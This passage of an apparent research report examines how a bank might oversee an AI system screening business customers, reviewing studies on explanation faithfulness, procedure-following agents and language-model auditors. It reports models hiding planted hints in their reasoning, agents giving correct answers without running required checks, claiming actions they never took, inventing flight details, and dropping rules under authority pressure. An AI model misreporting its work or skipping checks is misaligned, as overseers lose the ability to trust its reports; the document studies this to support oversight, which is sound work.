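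How people and AI share the work may be easier to change. Pairs did better on both comparisons when the person and the AI divided the task between them. The bank could have its system collect register entries and run sanctions searches while the analyst works out who controls the importer's foreign holding company. Her work would also give her information that the system lacks. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* warns that an AI may add little independent information, and two opinions drawn from the same facts are likely to share mistakes.

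Feedback may also help. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the studies behind the 2024 meta-analysis and found tentative evidence of higher synergy when participants learned whether their decisions had been right. Explanations were associated with better results when people had this feedback and worse results when they didn't. The next section covers experiments that vary the explanation itself.

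These comparisons are all between studies that differ in many other ways, so the bank can use them to choose what to test but not to prove what will work. Feedback is a good first thing to test because the planted errors would already provide it.

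## Do explanations help people catch errors, and are they true?

Suppose the bank's system recommends accepting the furniture importer, which is in fact a front company. An explanation is useful if it makes the analyst more likely to reject this recommendation without making her reject good ones. It is faithful if it reports what produced the recommendation. An explanation can have one of these properties without the other.

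Suppose the system based its recommendation mostly on the importer's accountant, because nearly all of the accountant's past clients were honest. Its written explanation leaves him out and covers the owners instead, including the fact that the file doesn't name whoever is behind the foreign holding company. The analyst looks into the holding company and discovers the fraud. The explanation was useful but unfaithful. A faithful one would have cited the accountant, whom the analyst had met the week before and liked, and the analyst might then have accepted the importer.

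Researchers therefore have to test usefulness on people and faithfulness on the model. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) distinguishes between explanations helping people predict what a model will do and helping them judge whether a given answer is right. The analyst mainly needs help judging the answer.

### Early experiments

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's advice whether or not it was right. In the same year, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tried making people think first, for example by having them decide before they saw the advice. People then followed wrong advice less often, but they liked the system less.

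*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) offers a reason for the disappointing results. Checking advice takes effort, and people skip it if the explanation doesn't make it easier. In the paper's maze experiments, explanations reduced over-reliance when they made checking the advice take less effort than solving the maze. At the bank, a link to the right page of the foreign register would make checking easier, while a paragraph praising the importer's ownership structure would only give the analyst more to read.

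Later reviews mostly support this. In the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, pointing out influential features or similar past examples had no effect on appropriate reliance, but making people think first improved it. However, *Justified or Just Convincing?* cites evidence that thinking first reduces over-reliance without improving appropriate reliance. That can happen if people become warier of all advice, including good advice. Some explanations persuade people without containing any useful information. Researchers call these "placebic", according to *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026).

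### Accepting more advice, good and bad

Two experiments tested explanations written by language models. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) asked 240 people whether used cars were overpriced and gave them advice from GPT-5.1, which was right 75% of the time. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) gave groups of 25 people science and mathematics problems that were too hard for them and asked them to judge a model's answers, half of which were wrong. The rejection rates for this second experiment were calculated from the paper's accuracy figures.

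| Experiment | What people saw with the advice | Accepted right advice | Rejected wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mishra and colleagues | No explanation | 69.9% | 40.0% |
| Mishra and colleagues | Written explanation | 74.6% | 37.7% |
| Palod and colleagues | No explanation | 60.9% | 47% |
| Palod and colleagues | Summary of the model's reasoning | 64.6% | 48% |
| Palod and colleagues | The model's full reasoning | 76.0% | 45% |
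| Palod and colleagues | Arguments for the answer | 75.0% | 42% |
| Palod and colleagues | Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 53% |

In the car experiment, explanations significantly improved decisions overall, but only because people accepted more advice and most of the advice was correct. The small fall in rejections of wrong advice could easily be due to chance. Every group would have done better by accepting all the advice, since even the most accurate group got only 66.9% of decisions right.

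Mishra and colleagues also showed some people two separate assessments, one based on the car's photographs and one on its specifications. This raised acceptance of right advice from 69.8% to 74.7% but cut rejection of wrong advice from 41.9% to 35.8%, and both changes were significant. The separate assessments changed people's behaviour only when they agreed. People treated agreement as proof that the advice was right, although the researchers had chosen the cars so that the advice was equally accurate whether or not the assessments agreed.

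The same change could be expensive for the bank. In 100 cases, 75 of them with correct advice, people would reject about 3.7 fewer correct recommendations and accept about 1.5 more incorrect ones. If these are all recommendations to accept, then at the earlier costs of 1 for each wrong rejection and 20 for each wrong acceptance, the bank saves about 4 and loses about 30.

Palod and colleagues conclude that full reasoning and one-sided arguments increase false trust, their term for the share of accepted answers that are wrong, but their own figures don't show this. False trust was highest among people who saw no explanation, at 47.3%, compared with 41.9% among those who saw the full reasoning. Arguments on both sides had the most promising result, as the only format that clearly raised both rates in the table. But each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so a difference of six percentage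 points is weak evidence. The bank could cheaply try this format on its planted errors.

### Explanations for doctors

The participants in those experiments weren't professionals. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. Some worked alone. The others had help from GPT-4, an older model, which gave them either a single diagnosis, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

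Radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a single diagnosis. However, GPT-4 was also right more often when asked to reason step by step, in 80% of cases instead of 75%. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where GPT-4's advice was right in every format or wrong in every format, showing the reasoning had no significant effect. A separate analysis that adjusted for whether the advice was correct still favoured showing the reasoning.

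Spitzer and colleagues say the reasoning helps physicians find and correct errors. But when the diagnosis and its explanation were both wrong, radiologists followed the advice 30.4% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% with a single diagnosis. The cases behind the two figures weren't identical, but they give no sign that the reasoning exposed mistakes. With a list of alternative diagnoses, radiologists followed the first suggestion in 80% of such cases. Like the sepsis experiment in the previous section, this suggests that listing alternatives doesn't protect people from bad advice.

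Other medical results point in several directions:

- In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists reached 79.9% balanced accuracy with AI predictions alone and 82.7% when they also saw explanations. Thirty-four of them improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.
- A review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describes 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Highlighting the influential parts of the scan raised it to only 88.5%, which was no significant improvement.
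- In an experiment with 457 clinicians that *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites, a biased model with explanations cut diagnostic accuracy by 9.1 percentage points. The explanations didn't help the clinicians recognise the bias.

*Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* gives a rough tally of 13 studies that measured performance. Five found that explanations improved it, six found no effect and two found that it got worse. In two of the reviewed studies, explanations lowered clinicians' trust when the advice was wrong, which is what a useful explanation should do. A hospital or bank can't assume its own explanations will have this effect.

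### "Why hold it instead of accepting it?"

When people ask why something happened, they often mean why it happened instead of something else they expected. The analyst who was about to accept the importer wants to know why the system recommends holding it. A contrastive explanation answers by giving only the considerations that separate the two options.

Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, generated such explanations automatically. Their 628 participants chose the best of seven exercises for fictional people. A model predicted which exercise a typical person would choose, based on the choices people made without AI help. Software then compared that exercise with the AI's recommendation on intensity, goals and preferences, and kept only the differences, which GPT-4 turned into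 prose. For someone who wanted to lose weight, for instance, the explanation might be that running does more for that goal than pilates.

In a later test without AI, participants who had seen contrastive explanations got 47% of answers right, compared with 39% for those who had seen ordinary explanations and 32% for those who had never had AI help. This gain could offset some of the possible loss of skill described in the previous section, but the test came straight after the training, so it doesn't show whether the gain lasts.

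The contrastive explanations didn't help people catch errors. Participants followed wrong recommendations 58% of the time with either kind of explanation. Making them choose first didn't help either, possibly because the explanation was then a criticism of their own choice and sounded more convincing. But the design of the experiment may have hidden a benefit. Whenever the AI was wrong, the alternative in the explanation was a worse exercise, so the comparison always favoured the AI's mistake. At the bank, the alternative to a wrong "accept" would often be "hold", the correct decision.

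Contrastive explanations can also be faithful if software computes them from an agent's actual plan. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) does this for agents that choose actions based on explicit beliefs, goals and preferences. One example agent fetches coffee from a staff kitchen. When asked why it took its owner's staff card, the agent gives six reasons, including that a colleague with a coffee machine is out of her office. When asked why it took that card instead of borrowing somebody else's, it gives only two reasons, that its owner's card was available and that it prefers to use it. Like MYCIN, the agent can answer because its plan is stored in a form that software can search.

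Winikoff then showed people scenarios with a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, and analysed 104 responses. People trusted the systems more with contrastive explanations than with full ones. But they trusted the systems no more with either kind of explanation than with none, and in two of the six scenarios full explanations made them less confident that the system had acted correctly. The study shows how to make explanations shorter and faithful, but not whether they are useful, because it measured trust and perceived understanding rather than whether people caught errors.

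### Experts and trainees

A new analyst may not know what an unexplained holding company implies, while a senior analyst needs only a reminder that the search is missing. Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, heard about a similar difference in interviews with 16 American workers in health care, finance and management. Expert clinicians wanted short signals they could quickly compare with their own judgement, while trainees needed fuller reasons that taught them how to think through a case. One radiologist wanted the software to warn him when it might perform less well because a scan was of poor quality or differed from the training data. He complained that the software currently treats every user alike.

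Bank staff had to explain loan decisions made by an automated system to customers who wanted to know what to change. One loan officer described two friends in very similar situations, one approved and the other refused, and had nothing to tell them. He considers an explanation useful if he can pass it on to a customer.

Some experiments suggest that inexperienced people gain the most from explanations and are also the easiest to mislead. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites a study in which less experienced clinicians benefited most and the most experienced didn't benefit significantly. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes research in which explanations increased automation bias among lay people, while experienced physicians resisted wrong advice better. Experience with AI may matter too. In *Can AI Explanations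 Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), when the AI wrongly disagreed with people's first choice and gave a text explanation, people without AI experience switched to the wrong answer in 73.3% of decisions. People with AI experience did so in 36.9%.

Experts sometimes want more detail. *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) found that experts were more critical than novices of how complete the explanations were, and concluded that experts need technical depth to diagnose errors. How much detail experts want may depend on their job. A radiologist with a full list of scans wants a quick warning, whereas someone deciding whether to trust a model at all needs to examine it. The bank's senior analyst and its risk department would probably disagree in the same way.

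### How an explanation can misreport its source

Feature attributions, counterfactuals and written reasoning are common kinds of explanation, and each can be wrong about the model in its own way.

A feature attribution divides a score among the inputs. SHAP, a popular method, gives each input its average effect across all the orders in which the inputs could be added. Suppose the bank's model gives a typical firm a 1% risk. Adding only the importer's foreign owner raises the risk to 4%, adding only its expected payments raises it to 2%, and adding both raises it to 6%. The foreign owner adds 3 points if it is added first and 4 if it is added second, so its share is 3.5 points. The payments add 1 point if they are added first and 2 if they are added second, so their share is 1.5. Together, the shares account for the whole rise from 1% to 6%.

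But most models can't leave an input out. The method fills the gap with values from other firms, which can create firms that don't exist, such as a village bakery with an importer's payments. The resulting shares partly describe how the model treats these imaginary firms. Slack and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, exploited this by building models that discriminated by race on real records but used harmless inputs on the artificial ones. The explanations largely hid the discrimination. Mishra and colleagues point out that even without deception, different attribution methods often produce conflicting explanations of the same model and case.

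A counterfactual explanation gives a change to the inputs that would change the result. For example, if the importer expected half the payments, its risk might fall to 4.5%, below the 4.8% threshold, and the system would recommend acceptance. This is easy to check by running the model on the altered file. The explanation can still mislead, because several changes may have the same effect, and naming the holding company's owner might matter more to an honest applicant than halving its business. A language model can also write a counterfactual without testing it, which may be how the fictional supplier in Fettke and colleagues' paper received an impossible promise about its score.

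Written reasoning is the hardest of these to verify. A language model writes its text a piece at a time, and each piece can influence what follows, so reasoning can have helped produce an answer only if it was written first. Even then, it may leave out something that influenced the answer. Users often don't see the original reasoning. Palod and colleagues note that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show what appear to be summaries.

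Their experiment also shows that explanations can be useful without being faithful. One model answered the problems and a different model wrote the arguments for and against each answer, so those arguments couldn't be an account of how the first model had reached its answer. Yet people rejected 53% of the wrong answers when they read these arguments, compared with 45% when they read the first model's own reasoning.

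### Do reasoning models disclose what drove their answers?

Researchers can test whether a model's explanation is true by planting an influence and checking whether the explanation mentions it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours a particular answer. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1's about 39%. In the other cases, the reasoning gave different grounds for the answer.

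Newer models have replaced both, so the percentages are out of date, but the method still works. The bank could add a note to 200 old files stating that the branch manager knows the applicant well. If the note changes 40 recommendations and the explanations mention it in 10 of those, the disclosure rate is 25%. The analyst can't replace this test by reading the explanations carefully. Palod and colleagues cite an experiment by Sharma and colleagues in which people found answers with unfaithful explanations as trustworthy as answers with genuine ones when they saw each answer alone.

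Written reasoning can still be useful when the disclosure rate is low. A model can use a hint without mentioning it, but it may have to write out the steps of a calculation that is too long to do otherwise. Developers therefore have people or other models read the reasoning for signs of mistakes or misconduct. This depends on the reasoning staying readable and informative, which may not last. In September 2026, OpenAI said that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, had become harder to monitor. A bank that moves to a more capable model might therefore get better recommendations but lose some of its ability to check how the model reached them.

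### Rudin's case for readable models

Rudin (2019), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that organisations should choose models that people can read directly. A separate explanation of a complicated model must be wrong in some cases, because an explanation that always matched the model could replace it. If an explanation agrees with the model on 90% of applications, it misdescribes the other 10%, and the analyst doesn't know which ones those are.

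A readable model, such as a points table or a short list of rules, serves as its own explanation, so the explanation is faithful. Rudin also disputes the assumption that readable models are much less accurate. Her best-known example is a list of three rules about age, sex and past offences that predicted new arrests about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict reoffending.

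*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) gives another example, a readable model that predicted deaths from pneumonia about as accurately as the best complicated models. The model rated patients with asthma as less likely to die, because hospitals had treated them more intensively. Doctors could see this dangerous mistake and remove it, but in a complicated model it might have gone unnoticed and led hospitals to send asthma patients home.

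Rudin's claim is strongest for tables of data in which each column has a clear meaning, and both examples use such data. The bank's risk score does too, since it depends on things like ownership and expected payments. Before it buys a complicated model, the bank should at least build a readable version and measure how much accuracy, if any, that version loses.

People can miss a model's errors even when they can read the model. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate apartment prices with a model's help. People who could see how the model worked were worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information. A readable model accurately shows how it reaches its answers, but its usefulness still needs to be tested with the people who will work with it.

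The main objection to Rudin's case is that much of the work now involves language. No existing readable model can match a large language model at translating a foreign register entry, searching for a holding company and writing to the importer. The bank would have to give up these abilities or accept a system whose explanations may be unfaithful.

Dividing the work between two models can reduce the problem. The language model reads the documents and fills in a form with each owner, each share and the page that names them. A readable model then calculates the risk from the form. The explanation of the score is faithful, though the language model may still have miscopied an owner's name or missed an owner. The analyst can check each entry against the page listed beside it, which is much easier than deciding whether to believe a paragraph of reasoning.

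## Does following a procedure make AI systems more reliable?

A form with a page number beside each entry helps the analyst only if the system opened those pages. A language model can write "no sanctions match" beside the importer's holding company without running a search, and the answer may still be correct. The case for the second view, that the system should be bound to the bank's written procedure, depends on how often this happens and whether preventing it improves decisions.

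### Written procedures as a test

*SOP-Bench* (Nandi, Datta and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents can follow standard operating procedures, using more than 1,800 tasks from ten kinds of work, including classifying dangerous goods, registering patients and checking business customers. In each task, the agent receives a procedure, a case and a set of software tools, and its answer can be compared with a correct result.

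A language model drafted the procedures, data and tools, and human experts checked them. Nandi and colleagues then made the tasks harder by adding irrelevant background and outdated alternatives to the procedures. For some tasks they also added tools that resembled the right ones but weren't needed. Real procedures can be just as confusing. One patient registration procedure from a Texas health centre requires staff to verify insurance in two separate steps but doesn't explain how, so an agent has to guess what experienced staff already know.

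In results from mid-2025, the two types of agent that Nandi and colleagues tested succeeded in 27% and 48% of tasks on average. When the agents had many more tools than a task needed, they used a wrong one nearly every time. *One Step at a Time* (Schabert and Peters, 2026) cites later results in which Claude 4 Opus succeeded in 72.4% of tasks and the newer Claude 4.5 Sonnet in 63.3%, so a newer model doesn't always follow procedures better.

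### One step at a time

The usual way to make an agent follow a procedure is to put the whole text in its prompt. Schabert, who works at Amazon Web Services, and Peters compared this with a server that releases one step at a time. The agent carries out each step and reports the result in a fixed format before it receives the next step, so it can't see what comes later.

Suppose the bank's procedure for the importer has five steps:

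1. Fetch the applicant's register entry and list its owners.
2. Fetch a register entry for every owner that is a company.
3. Search the sanctions lists for every owner.
4. Compare the expected payments with those of similar businesses.
5. Recommend a decision.

If all five steps were in its prompt, the agent could fetch the first register entry, see two local names and a plausible furniture business, and recommend acceptance. The server first gives it only step 1, and the agent reports three owners. It must then report on the holding company's register entry before it receives step 3, and on the sanctions searches before it receives step 4. An analyst reading the five short reports can notice that the third lists two searches for three owners.

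The server wouldn't necessarily detect this. In the design that Schabert and Peters describe, it sends the next step when the agent reports that the current one is complete. An agent could report two searches, or a search it never ran, and still receive step 4. To prevent this, the bank would need ordinary software that compares each report with a log of the tools the agent used.

### Better adherence, similar accuracy

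Schabert and Peters ran 15,475 trials on 13 kinds of work from SOP-Bench, using four models that anyone can download. Both methods used the same procedures. The main results exclude one kind of work because it has too many branches for their measure of adherence.

A trial counts as adherent if the agent called at least half of the tools expected for the task. A grounded success is a correct answer from an adherent trial. This measure separates an agent that checked the importer from one that guessed correctly. In the table, the first figure in each pair is for agents given the whole procedure in the prompt, and the second is for agents given one step at a time.

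| Model | Adherent trials | Grounded success | Change in all correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B (smallest) | 76% → 95% | 61.0% → 67.5% | +2.3 points, not significant |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 86% → 97% | 78.6% → 79.0% | −2.5 points |
| GLM 5 | 92% → 99% | 84.8% → 82.0% | −4.7 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 95% → 99% | 85.5% → 83.8% | −3.8 points |

The share of trials in which agents answered correctly without following the procedure fell from 2.1–4.5% to 0.2–0.3%. The smallest model's grounded success rose by 6.5 percentage points, but about two-thirds of this gain came from replacing correct guesses with correct answers reached by following the procedure. The more capable models had no significant gain in grounded success and gave fewer correct answers overall.

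Step-by-step delivery therefore gives the bank better evidence of what the system did, but it doesn't make a capable model right more often. It also makes some models more predictable. On the dangerous goods procedure, GLM used six different sequences of tools when it had the whole text and one when it received the steps separately. Ministral became less predictable, using about 1.5 times as many different sequences with separate steps as with the whole text.

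Rewriting the procedures improved accuracy far more than changing how the agent received them. Before the main experiment, Schabert and Peters rewrote each procedure as explicit rules covering what the agent must, should or may do, which tool to use, what thresholds apply and how to handle unusual cases. In a preliminary study with DeepSeek, this raised grounded success from 60.6% to 78.4%. When the agent received the rewritten steps one at a time, grounded success was 77.8%. Adding words such as "must" without the other details had hardly any effect.

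However, the share of DeepSeek's correct answers that were ungrounded rose from 0.3% to 5.1% with the clearer text. Schabert and Peters attribute this to the model inferring answers from the explicit rules without calling the tools. A bank that wants more accurate recommendations should probably start by rewriting its procedure, but it would then have more reason to check that the system carries out the steps.

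### Checking a business customer

One of the benchmark's procedures, called Know Your Business, resembles the importer's application. Each model attempted 90 of these tasks with each method.

| Model | Correct, whole procedure | Of which grounded | Correct, one step at a time | Of which grounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 50 | 28 | 39 | 36 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 73 | 37 | 35 | 35 |
| GLM 5 | 65 | 45 | 50 | 50 |
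| Kimi K2.5 | 71 | 37 | 54 | 54 |

When the prompt contained the whole procedure, 31–49% of each model's correct answers were ungrounded, meaning that the agent had used fewer than half of the prescribed tools. Schabert and Peters write that the agents reached these answers without using any of the tools, but their definition would also include agents that used some.

The server eliminated nearly all the ungrounded answers, but every model also got fewer tasks right. DeepSeek did worst, with its correct answers falling from 73 to 35. A manager at the bank could reasonably question whether preventing DeepSeek's ungrounded answers is worth losing so many correct ones.

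The answer depends on what the bank wants the check to catch. An agent can often guess correctly from an application form if the applicant filled it in honestly, but the owners of a front company won't. An agent that skips the sanctions search can score well on a test with few sanctioned owners but fail on the customers the search is for. This doesn't excuse the DeepSeek agent's 55 wrong answers. Even Kimi, the best model with the server, got 36 of 90 wrong, which is far too many for a system that recommends which accounts to open.

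Faulty tools can also make a careful agent look worse than a careless one. Schabert and Peters excluded a warehouse inspection procedure because one of its tools decided whether a barcode matched by checking whether the order number was even. The tool's results differed from the benchmark's answers in 62 of 150 cases, so an agent that relied on it could get at most 58.7% right. With the whole procedure, DeepSeek read the barcode result straight from the case data and got 57% right. It got 45% right when it followed the steps. If the bank's sanctions software missed foreign spellings, a perfect step record would show only that the agent had used the software.

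### How much of the gain comes from the design

Some of the rise in adherence was inevitable, as Schabert and Peters acknowledge. An agent that can't receive step 5 until it has reported on steps 1 to 4 is bound to call more tools than one that can skip to the end.

Their definition of adherence is also lenient. If the importer's application called for four tools, an agent could leave out the foreign register and the sanctions search and still pass. When Schabert and Peters required every expected tool, two models had lower adherence with the server than with the prompt (84% versus 87% for GLM, and 83% versus 89% for Kimi). This reversal is uncertain too, because SOP-Bench doesn't list the tools each task requires. The server looks worse if researchers infer the list from successful trials with the whole procedure, but the prompt looks worse by a similar margin if they infer it from successful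 trials with the server.

The measure also doesn't account for how an agent uses a tool. An agent that left the holding company out of its sanctions search would still get full credit for using the sanctions tool.

Other differences make it hard to isolate the effect of releasing one step at a time. With each step, the server sent short instructions that the prompt didn't include, such as to treat an empty reply from a tool as a success. That instruction would be dangerous at a bank, where an empty reply from a sanctions database could mean either that there is no match or that the database is down. Schabert and Peters also corrected errors in the procedures using records of the step-by-step method on the same tasks they later used for the evaluation. This could have favoured that method.

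Cost is unlikely to be an obstacle. The server made each trial 2.1 to 2.9 times as expensive, but for Kimi the cost rose only from about two cents to just over four. At that price, processing 300 applications a day would cost about $13 daily.

### Branches and faulty steps

The effect of step-by-step delivery varied widely between procedures. Averaged over the four models, grounded success rose by 39.8 points in detecting fake traffic, where agents had often abandoned the procedure when given the whole text at once. It fell by 21.6 points in classifying videos and by 14.0 points in one version of a referral-abuse detection task. Schabert and Peters attribute these losses to branching procedures, in which an agent may need to know a later step to handle the current one correctly.

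At the bank, for example, step 3 might tell the agent to request ownership papers from any foreign company, while step 6 exempts companies listed on a stock exchange. For a listed company, an agent that has the whole procedure can skip the request, but an agent that receives one step at a time sends it before reaching the exemption.

The same limitation stops an agent from correcting a badly written procedure. In a pilot test on customer service, the procedure required the agent to decide whether a case needed escalation before checking whether it had already resolved the case, so the agent chose escalation too early. Performance with the server was 14 points lower than with the prompt. The step records showed where the error occurred, and another agent reordered the questions within a minute, which reduced the gap to 4 points.

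This is a good argument for keeping step records, but the researchers found the fault because they knew the right answers. If the bank had only the records, it would see that the system consistently followed the procedure and might conclude that it was working correctly. The bank would need test applications with known outcomes, such as the planted errors described earlier, to discover that the procedure itself was wrong.

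Schabert and Peters suggest that a future server could choose the next step based on the results so far. This would work well where ordinary software can decide between branches. For example, if the importer's register entry lists a company as an owner, the server could add a search for that company's entry. It wouldn't help with questions of judgement, such as whether the expected payments make sense.

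### Successful cases with broken rules

An agent can complete a task correctly and still mislead the customer. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) looked for such cases in τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve airline passengers and online shoppers played by another language model. The benchmark judges success mainly by the result, such as whether the agent left the booking database in the right state.

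Cao and colleagues at the travel technology company Amadeus call their method procedure-aware evaluation. They counted a success as clean only if the agent also obeyed the policy of the company it represented, described that policy correctly, did what it told the customer it was doing, reported data accurately, respected the customer's wishes and answered their questions.

| Model | Retail: reported success | Retail: clean success | Airline: reported success | Airline: clean success |
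|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

Between 27% and 78% of the reported successes failed at least one of the extra tests. These tests also changed the ranking. In retail, Mistral had more reported successes than Kimi but fewer that passed every test. The models tended to fail in different ways. GPT-5 repeatedly said it would carry out an action the customer had confirmed, then didn't. Mistral invented flight details and miscalculated refunds.

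These percentages overstate how often agents broke company rules, because they also include otherwise successful cases in which a question went unanswered. A bank would want to count those cases separately from violations such as forbidden refunds.

A more serious problem is that GPT-5 judged all three models, including itself, and came out best. Cao and colleagues manually reviewed all 131 airline successes that GPT-5 had marked as faulty and agreed with 94–95% of its decisions. This suggests that few of these marks were wrong, but a review of marked cases can't show how many faults GPT-5 missed, or whether it missed more in its own work. To find that out, people would also have to review some of the successes that it passed.

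### What agents leave out

Ordinary software can do some of this judging if someone first turns the procedure into exact checks. *MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) automated much of the work of writing them. Its checks can require an agent to use a tool with particular details, forbid it from using a tool, or require one action before another. A check for the importer could require a sanctions search under the holding company's name before any recommendation. The system that searched only for the two local owners would fail it.

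A language model writes these checks and may get them wrong, so MANTRA has it write two separate descriptions of the same part of a manual. One is a list of checks for a particular case, and the other is a general model of which actions the manual allows and when. A solver, a program that finds solutions to logical formulas, then looks for sequences of actions that satisfy one description but violate the other.

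Suppose the bank's list of checks requires a sanctions search but doesn't specify when, while the general model allows a recommendation only after the search. The solver finds a sequence in which the agent recommends acceptance first and searches afterwards. This sequence passes the checks but breaks the general model, so one of the two descriptions must be wrong. A language model repairs whichever seems wrong, and the solver runs again.

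Anand and colleagues allowed up to five rounds of repair and discarded cases that still had conflicts. The final benchmark kept 285 of the 703 generated test cases. The same language model wrote both descriptions, so it could have misread the manual the same way twice without the solver finding a conflict. Anand and colleagues inspected every case that passed and found no such error.

They then tested six models, most of them small, five times on each task. Of the 10,895 checks the agents failed, 76% involved an action the agent never took, 20% a forbidden action, and 2% actions in the wrong order. Most of the missing actions were look-ups. In one retail task, a customer wanted to swap an item in an order. Two small models changed the order immediately in all five attempts. A larger one, Qwen3.6, looked up the order and the items first, found that the order could no longer be changed, and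 did not change it.

Agents can defer too much as well as too little. In the three customer service manuals, the most common forbidden action was handing the customer to a person when the agent was supposed to deal with the request itself.

If agents mostly fail by leaving steps out, the bank may not need to control the order of the steps. It could give the agent the whole procedure and let it work in any order, while software blocks the final recommendation until the log contains every required look-up under the right name. Because the agent could still look ahead, this design should avoid much of the harm that fixed steps did on branching tasks. Schabert and Peters didn't test it, but it fits the kind of frame Calvanese and colleagues propose.

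The 2% figure may be misleading. An agent that never runs a search can't run it too late, so better agents might fail fewer checks overall, but a larger share of their mistakes might be in the order of actions. The models tested were also far from reliable. GPT-5.4-mini passed 35.4% of the retail tests on average, and only 24.6% of them in all five attempts.

### When a senior executive is in a hurry

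In all these tests, nobody tried to talk the agent out of following the rules. At a real bank, a director might write that the importer is an important client and needs an account today.

*Beyond Goodhart's Law* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces MAC-Bench, a benchmark for studying such pressure. It contains 847 rules, drawn from privacy law, the EU's AI Act and security standards, and 4,128 scenarios in which breaking a rule makes the task easier. The requests appeal to authority, urgency or sympathy, or are deliberately vague. An auditor examines the log of everything the agent did. The compliance rate is the average share of applicable rules that the agent followed, with more weight on the serious ones.

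Without pressure, six models had compliance rates of 94–99%. An appeal to authority reduced compliance the most, by an average of 48.8 percentage points. GPT-5's rate fell from 99.1% to 40.2%. When Zhao and colleagues combined authority with urgency, 12 models had compliance rates of only 18–52% but completed 82–98% of their tasks.

The way the researchers organised the agents explains part of this. They tested the 12 models in AutoGen, a framework that divides the work among several agents. GPT-4o had a compliance rate of 38.5% in AutoGen and 72.1% as a single agent. Zhao and colleagues suggest that each agent in a group concentrates on its own task and none tracks the whole policy.

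MetaGPT, a framework in which the agents follow a standard operating procedure, had a compliance rate of 65.7%, lower than the single agent's. This is weak evidence against procedures, because MetaGPT's procedure describes how a product manager, an architect and an engineer divide up software work. The privacy and security rules were in the prompt, as they were for every framework. A procedure is unlikely to improve compliance with a rule that isn't one of its steps.

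The exact percentages deserve little weight. Language models generated the scenarios and the simulated workplaces, the auditor can also be a language model, and newer models have replaced most of those tested. But the pattern is plausible, because a model given a rule and a conflicting request in the same prompt may follow the request. A director's message can't change account software that requires two staff approvals, although it could still persuade the staff to approve. The bank can test the effect of pressure by adding such a message to some old applications and counting how many more steps the agent skips.

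### Auditing with another language model

If the bank processes 300 applications a day, each in five steps, it will have 1,500 daily step reports. Nobody has time to read them all, so the bank will be tempted to have another language model read them.

*The Stability Trap* (Shergadwala, 2026) tested whether such auditors give the same answer each time. Shergadwala works at Workday, a human resources software company, and used two writing tasks from that field, performance reviews and statements about an employee's career goals. Four models judged 320 of these texts against yes-or-no questions, such as whether a review was under 200 words or had a constructive tone. Each model repeated the full set of judgments 90 times.

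A judge's verdicts on the same question agreed more than 99% of the time, but its reasons often changed. When judges checked the length of a performance review, the most common word count appeared in only 19% of runs on average. A judge might pass a text once because it had 185 words, and again because it had 192. On questions of tone and style, the most common reason appeared in 35–83% of runs. Reasons were much more stable when the evidence was a specific item in the text. When judges checked whether a review mentioned at least two of the employee's projects, they gave the same reason 96% of the time.

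The study compared reasons strictly, treating counts of 155 and 156 words as different. The agreement on verdicts is less impressive than it sounds because the study measured the judges' consistency, not their accuracy. A judge that approved every text would agree with itself 100% of the time. The employee data were synthetic, and the four models are now old.

Shergadwala recommends using ordinary code for anything that code can verify and keeping language models for questions of meaning or style. At the bank, ordinary code should therefore compare the list of owners with the list of sanctions searches, while a language model could check whether the letter to the importer is polite and clear.

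He left out conditional instructions, such as "if the employee is eligible, mention it". When the mention is missing, a judge that sees only the text can't tell whether the employee was ineligible or the writer ignored the rule. Many of the bank's rules are also conditional, including the one that requires a second register entry if an owner is a company. An auditor therefore needs the facts of the case as well as the record of what the agent did. The bank's software should take the list of owners directly from the register, because an agent that overlooked the holding company would also have left it out of its report.

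## Who answers for a wrong decision that a system advised?

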